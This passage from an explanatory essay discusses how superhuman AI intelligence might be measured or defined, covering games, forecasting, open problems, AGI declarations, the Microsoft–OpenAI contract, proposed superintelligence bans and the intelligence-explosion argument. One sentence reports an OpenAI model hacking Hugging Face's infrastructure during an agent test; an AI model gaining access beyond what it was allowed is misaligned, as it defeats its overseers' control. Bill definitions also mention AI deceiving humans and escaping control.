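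These results resemble system X's, with very high scores in some domains and below-human scores in others. Longer tasks can fix a test that has become too easy, but they don't solve the problem of marking work that has no agreed answer.

### Tests without a human ceiling

Some tests don't need an examiner who already knows the answers. In a two-player game, players are measured against their opponents, so a better opponent makes the test harder. Chess ratings also measure the gap between players. A player rated 400 points above another is expected to score about ten times as much in their games, though this doesn't mean the stronger player has ten times the ability.

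Games also have limits as a test of ability. No chess player can do better than perfect play, and the strongest programs now draw so often that organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. Results may not produce a ranking, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. The outcome also depends on which games someone chooses for the test.

Forecasting questions can also test for superhuman ability. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are set, so a model can't have memorised them, and a forecaster can in principle beat every person. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22. A superintelligence might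 therefore be only slightly better than good human forecasters on many questions, because the remaining error is chance. Showing a difference as small as the one in this example with reasonable confidence would take roughly 340 independent questions, and a test of ten-year forecasts would take ten years.

Unsolved problems offer the most room above the human level, and AI systems have recently been solving them. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic has since cut the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so this is a fair comparison with a whole research field. In software security, *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating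 system, each of which could give an ordinary user extra privileges on a computer.

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of superhuman ability than a perfect score on a test that people wrote, but it's hard to build a scale from solved problems. Some problems stay open because they are very difficult and others because hardly anyone has tried them, so counting solutions doesn't measure how far a system is above people. Each problem can serve as a test only once, and a person often shares the credit, as Alpöge does. The method also needs problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. When only people can judge the work, as with the tests that models designed for METR, they might rate a system far better than themselves no higher than one that is slightly better.

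## What claims about superhuman general intelligence can still say

If people can't measure how far a system is above them, perhaps they should stop making claims about superhuman general intelligence. A sceptic could argue for this in three steps:

1. There is no agreed self-sufficient definition of general intelligence.
2. Nobody can test a claim about a quantity that has no definition.
3. So claims about superhuman general intelligence are empty.

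The first step is true. The universal intelligence score needs a reference machine, perplexity needs a text, learning efficiency needs a list of tasks, and "human-level" needs particular humans. Nobody has found an internal process that could replace them. The second step is false as a general rule, though it sounds just as obvious, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The argument matters outside philosophy because people use it against legislation. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, opposes a federal ban partly because no "technical, scientific or legal definition" determines when a model has become superintelligent. Raus also predicts that a ban would stop AI models from improving at all. Both claims could be true if a vague law frightened companies away from anything a prosecutor might call superintelligence. That danger is a reason to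 draft the law carefully, but it doesn't show that no machine could far surpass people.

### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a more careful version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "the slippery concepts of 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence'" have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI. They object that comparisons of intelligence between species have no clear meaning, let alone a single scale, and that what matters is *power*, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence.

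People today have nearly the same brains as people who lived before farming, but they can dam rivers and alter the climate because they have inherited knowledge and tools. On this view, a more capable AI system is another tool that adds to human power, provided people keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power. They expect directing and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

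The distinction between intelligence and power is useful for policy. A mediocre official with access to a country's power grid can do more damage than a genius without it, and a government can restrict access without measuring anyone's intelligence. But power is no easier to measure than intelligence, since nobody has a scale for comparing a general with a central banker. Intelligence and power are also not fully separate, because a capable system may obtain access that nobody gave it. Raus mentions a case in which an OpenAI model hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of autonomous agents.

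Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that advanced AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits any forecaster and human stubbornness limits any persuader. A long enough forecasting tournament could refute the first prediction without a definition of intelligence.

Some of the disagreement is about names, since two people could agree about what AI systems will do and still disagree about whether to call them "normal technology". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines company bosses handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The reply suggests that such systems would be AGI, or at least very close to it.

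### Thermometers before temperature

Physicists tested claims about temperature long before they could define it. Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit was making reliable mercury thermometers by the 1710s, and in 1724 he reported that the boiling point of water depends on air pressure. In the 1760s Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Lord Kelvin didn't propose a scale independent of the behaviour of any particular substance until 1848.

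In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he trusted the air thermometers. Researchers can check measures of intelligence in a similar way. Perplexity does fairly well among today's language models, since Ivanov found that changing the mixture of test texts made little difference. The universal intelligence score does badly in theory, because changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking.

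So the second step of the sceptical argument is false. But early physicists studying temperature had an advantage that students of intelligence lack. Heat flows by itself only from a hotter body to a colder one, so anyone could find out which of two bodies was hotter by putting them in contact. These comparisons gave a consistent order, since if A was hotter than B, and B than C, then A was hotter than C. Physicists only had to find a good scale for that order. There is no equivalent test for comparing two minds. One may be better at programming and the other at negotiation, and even in a single game, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

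Some undefined quantities turn out not to be real. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They made testable claims about it, noticed that metals get heavier when they burn, and eventually gave up the idea. Intelligence could be real, like temperature, or not, like phlogiston, or it could turn out to be several quantities. Research can make progress in any of these cases.

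### Clear cases and continuous scales

Another reply is that people can recognise clear examples of a thing without knowing its exact boundary. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made this argument in a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, which is quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They concede that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Still, humans clearly have it and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. We judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and they think the same kind of evidence now shows that some AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

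People agree about calculators and humans, and these clear cases refute the idea that the term is meaningless. They help less with language models, which resemble each in some ways. Several philosophers made this point in comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin returned to the giant lookup table and argued that how a system produces its answers is part of the evidence. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary starts from a definition based on the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias". He argued that if humans set the standard, their control of their own bodies should count too.

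The four researchers' reply to one objection conflicts directly with Chollet's definition of intelligence. Critics say that language models need vastly more data than children, and the researchers reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. So the same model can be a clear case of intelligence under one family of definitions and a doubtful case under another.

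There is no familiar example of *superhuman* general intelligence. The term still has meaning because we can describe a clear case, such as a system that outdoes every person and every organisation at everything they try. Nobody would dispute that such a system was superhuman, but all the systems people actually have to classify are less clear.

Google DeepMind's researchers add that we can distinguish points on a continuum without a threshold if they are far enough apart. Everest is a mountain even though no exact height separates hills from mountains. This argument works for hills and mountains because height puts them all in one order. System X beat people at mathematics and programming but lost to them at negotiation, so whether it ranks above them depends on how much weight each ability gets, and no choice of threshold changes that. The argument is therefore sound when one system beats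 another at nearly everything, but weak when their abilities are uneven, as those of current models are.

### Replacing the word with feats

A speaker can often avoid the difficulty by leaving out the word "superhuman". They can replace "AI will be superhuman by 2030" with a list of tasks that one system will do by then, under stated conditions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten such tasks, including following a film well enough to explain what is going on and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. According to AGI Society, they regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

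This definition depends on somebody choosing the list, and two lists can give different verdicts. But each verdict is about something definite, so people who disagree about intelligence can still agree on whether a system followed the film.

People who call a system general usually mean that it could also do things nobody has thought to ask for, which a list of tasks leaves out. A developer who knows the ten tasks can also prepare for them. One remedy is to let a critic choose new tasks after the developer has frozen the system. If a model succeeds at 95 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large collection that its developers have never seen, it would probably succeed at most of the rest of that collection, though we couldn't conclude the same about tasks outside it. This is still a much stronger test of generality than a published list, and it requires no theory of what intelligence is.

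Restating a claim can also reveal that it had less content than it seemed to. For example, "A superintelligence could solve any problem" can't be restated as a plausible list of problems it could solve, because some problems have no solution and others depend on experiments that take years. A more specific claim, such as "A superintelligence could design a vaccine within a week of receiving a virus's genetic sequence", could be proved wrong.

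### AGI arrives, without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society, which quotes both, points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

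Huang had made a more specific prediction in March 2024, quoted by TRT World, that in about five years AI would do well on every test the computer industry could imagine. That prediction doesn't mention intelligence, and anyone can check it in 2029.

AGI Society compared Astra with the tests and frameworks researchers have proposed. The evidence included Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with special software and OpenAI's own figures. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. By Huang's 2024 standard, a model that fails more than half of one test hasn't yet reached general intelligence. Researchers had also proposed several tests that nobody had given to Astra.

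AGI Society also raises the question of which system achieved which result. An internal model stronger than Astra found OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Claims that "AI" has reached some level often combine the best results of several systems, but a definition of AGI normally describes a single system.

Brockman's remark has too many possible meanings rather than none. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said so in 2023, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself,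 though it works faster. Agüera y Arcas adds that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Once a speaker picks one of these meanings, the claim becomes true or false, or at least open to evidence.

### A contract that depended on the word

For several years a great deal of money depended on one of these meanings. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft rights only to pre-AGI technology and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. In 2024 the philosopher Nick Bostrom joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI arrives whenever OpenAI decides to end its obligations to Microsoft.

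The companies changed these terms twice. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. This replaced a definition with a procedure, much as courts ask a jury whether someone acted reasonably instead of defining "reasonable" in advance.

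In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology had progressed. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032, although it is no longer exclusive. Because both dates are fixed, Brockman's announcement in September didn't end the payments or the licence. The two companies had strong reasons to settle what AGI means and enough money to hire experts, but they found it easier to agree on terms that didn't depend on a definition.

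### What campaigners and lawmakers would ban

A contract can use a date instead of defining AGI, but a ban has to identify what it forbids. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to the statement, leading companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

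Legislators have written several definitions. S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. S. 2938, another 2025 bill, would define superintelligence partly by its autonomy and its potential to modify itself to escape human control, according to Congress Docket's summary. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the bill's target differently from the press release introducing the bill on 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

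| Source of the wording | How good | Compared with | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | significantly better | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S. 2604, on AGI | potentially equal or better | human intelligence | most cognitive tasks |
| S. 2938, on superintelligence | superhuman | not specified | "across domains" |
| Sanders and Casar's early summary | equal or better | human performance | a broad range of domains or tasks |
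| Their announcement on 23 September | better | human performance | most domains |

The change between the last two rows matters a great deal because most researchers would call a system AGI if it only equaled people over a broad range of tasks, and Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks think such systems already exist. The later wording requires the system to be better than people, but whether it is better in "most domains" depends on how someone counts domains. System X beats people in mathematics and programming but not in negotiation, so the ban would cover it because it wins in two of three domains. If a regulator split negotiation into commercial and diplomatic, X would win in only two of four, and the ban would no longer cover it.

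The definition also covers any system with sufficient capabilities to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This second half is about power rather than intelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer. It describes what the sponsors fear, but an inspector can't test for it by letting a system try, so any verdict would have to rest on less direct evidence.

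The bill lists six such signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

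These are named abilities, so a tester could check for each one without defining intelligence. But without further qualification, "deceive humans" covers a poker program that bluffs. Reason notes that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would ban leading models already in use as well as superintelligence. Some supporters may want that. The article adds that criminal penalties would reach reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Those penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, so loose wording would also be a risk for the sponsors.

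The AI researcher Pei Wang was right to tell TRT World that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible", but a law needs only one definition that serves its purpose. Although people mature gradually, the law in most countries makes them adults on their 18th birthday because age is easy to check and tracks maturity well enough. S. 2938 does something similar for the systems it would have officials test, defining a system as "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Congress Docket notes that Congress could approve a different definition later.

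That threshold is clear, but it will probably go out of date faster than a legal age does, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the testing programme would help Congress determine the potential for AI systems to reach superintelligence, so officials wouldn't need to know in advance what superintelligence is. It seems sensible to use a crude but checkable rule to decide which systems get tested, and to judge more carefully once results come in.

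The legal meaning of "superintelligence" may also change. According to Roll Call, President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Business Today reports that the new term is supposed to "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the definition of artificial intelligence in existing law, but the administration hasn't yet defined it. If the term came to mean any AI, it would include spam filters, and a ban on superintelligence would depend even more on how the ban defined the word.

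### Intelligence explosions and the missing scale

Good's argument that machines could design ever better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion, requires much more from a definition than a law does. The definition must let us compare the size of one improvement with the size of the next, not just divide systems into two groups.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption this argument depends on and called it the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that if one system is more intelligent than another by some proportion, it is better by at least that proportion at designing intelligent systems. If each system designs its successor and the first successor is 20% more intelligent, each later one will be at least 20% more intelligent than the one before it, so the improvements don't shrink.

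The choice of scale can determine whether the thesis is true of a series of systems. Here are four systems, each of which designed the next, scored on three scales.

| System | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 272 |
| Second | 120 | 11 | 332 |
| Third | 144 | 12 | 422 |
| Fourth | 173 | 13 | 563 |
| Gains | 20%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 9%, 8% | 22%, 27%, 33% |

All three scales rank the systems in the same order, and simple formulas convert each scale into the others. On scale A the thesis holds exactly, on scale B it fails because the gains shrink, and on scale C the gains grow. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer one scale, and current benchmark indexes get their units from the statistical method, not from any natural unit of ability. So until someone gives a reason to prefer one scale, the thesis has no definite truth value for these four systems.

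The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the thesis for other reasons. One is that research tends to get harder as a field matures. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that in tasks such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in ratings.

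The interpretation of the chess evidence also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computing power, then add 600 points. A 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold ratio of expected scores, so 600 points multiply that ratio by about 32. Measured by the ratio, ability grows roughly as the square root of computing power, which is slower than proportional growth but much faster than the ratings suggest. Chess results can't establish which measure corresponds to intelligence.

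The evidence from chips is stronger, because transistors and researchers both come in natural units that anyone can count. But it doesn't settle what would happen with AI. If a company could copy its AI researchers cheaply, needing 18 times as many might not slow it down much. If computing power were the bottleneck, the extra copies would mostly wait to run experiments.

Chalmers recognized that intelligence is hard to define, so he based his argument for an intelligence explosion on any ability G that meets two conditions. Systems with more G must be at least proportionately better at making systems with more G, and G must roughly track the abilities people care about. An explosion in G would then bring one in those abilities too. This argument doesn't refer to intelligence, but it still needs a scale for G, and someone has to find a G that meets both conditions.

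Time is the most promising measure, because hours and months have a real zero. Suppose a system takes 12 months to design its successor, each successor works 20% faster than the one before, and every improvement is equally hard to make. The second generation takes 10 months, the third a little over 8, and any number of generations would fit within 72 months of the start. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but much could change first. If every generation takes 12 months instead, progress continues at a steady pace, without an intelligence explosion.

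This makes the claim checkable, provided it has a fixed target, such as the time researchers need to halve the computing power it takes to train a system to a given level on a given test. Computing power has a natural unit and the level stays the same, so nobody has to compare the size of gains at different levels. If that time kept shrinking because AI was doing more of the research, that would be good evidence of the feedback that Good described. It would be much weaker evidence of how far the resulting systems could surpass people.

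According to Reason, METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research, which suggests that some feedback already exists. But METR measured the speed-up on a benchmark index, which is a less suitable measure because its units may not all represent the same amount of improvement.
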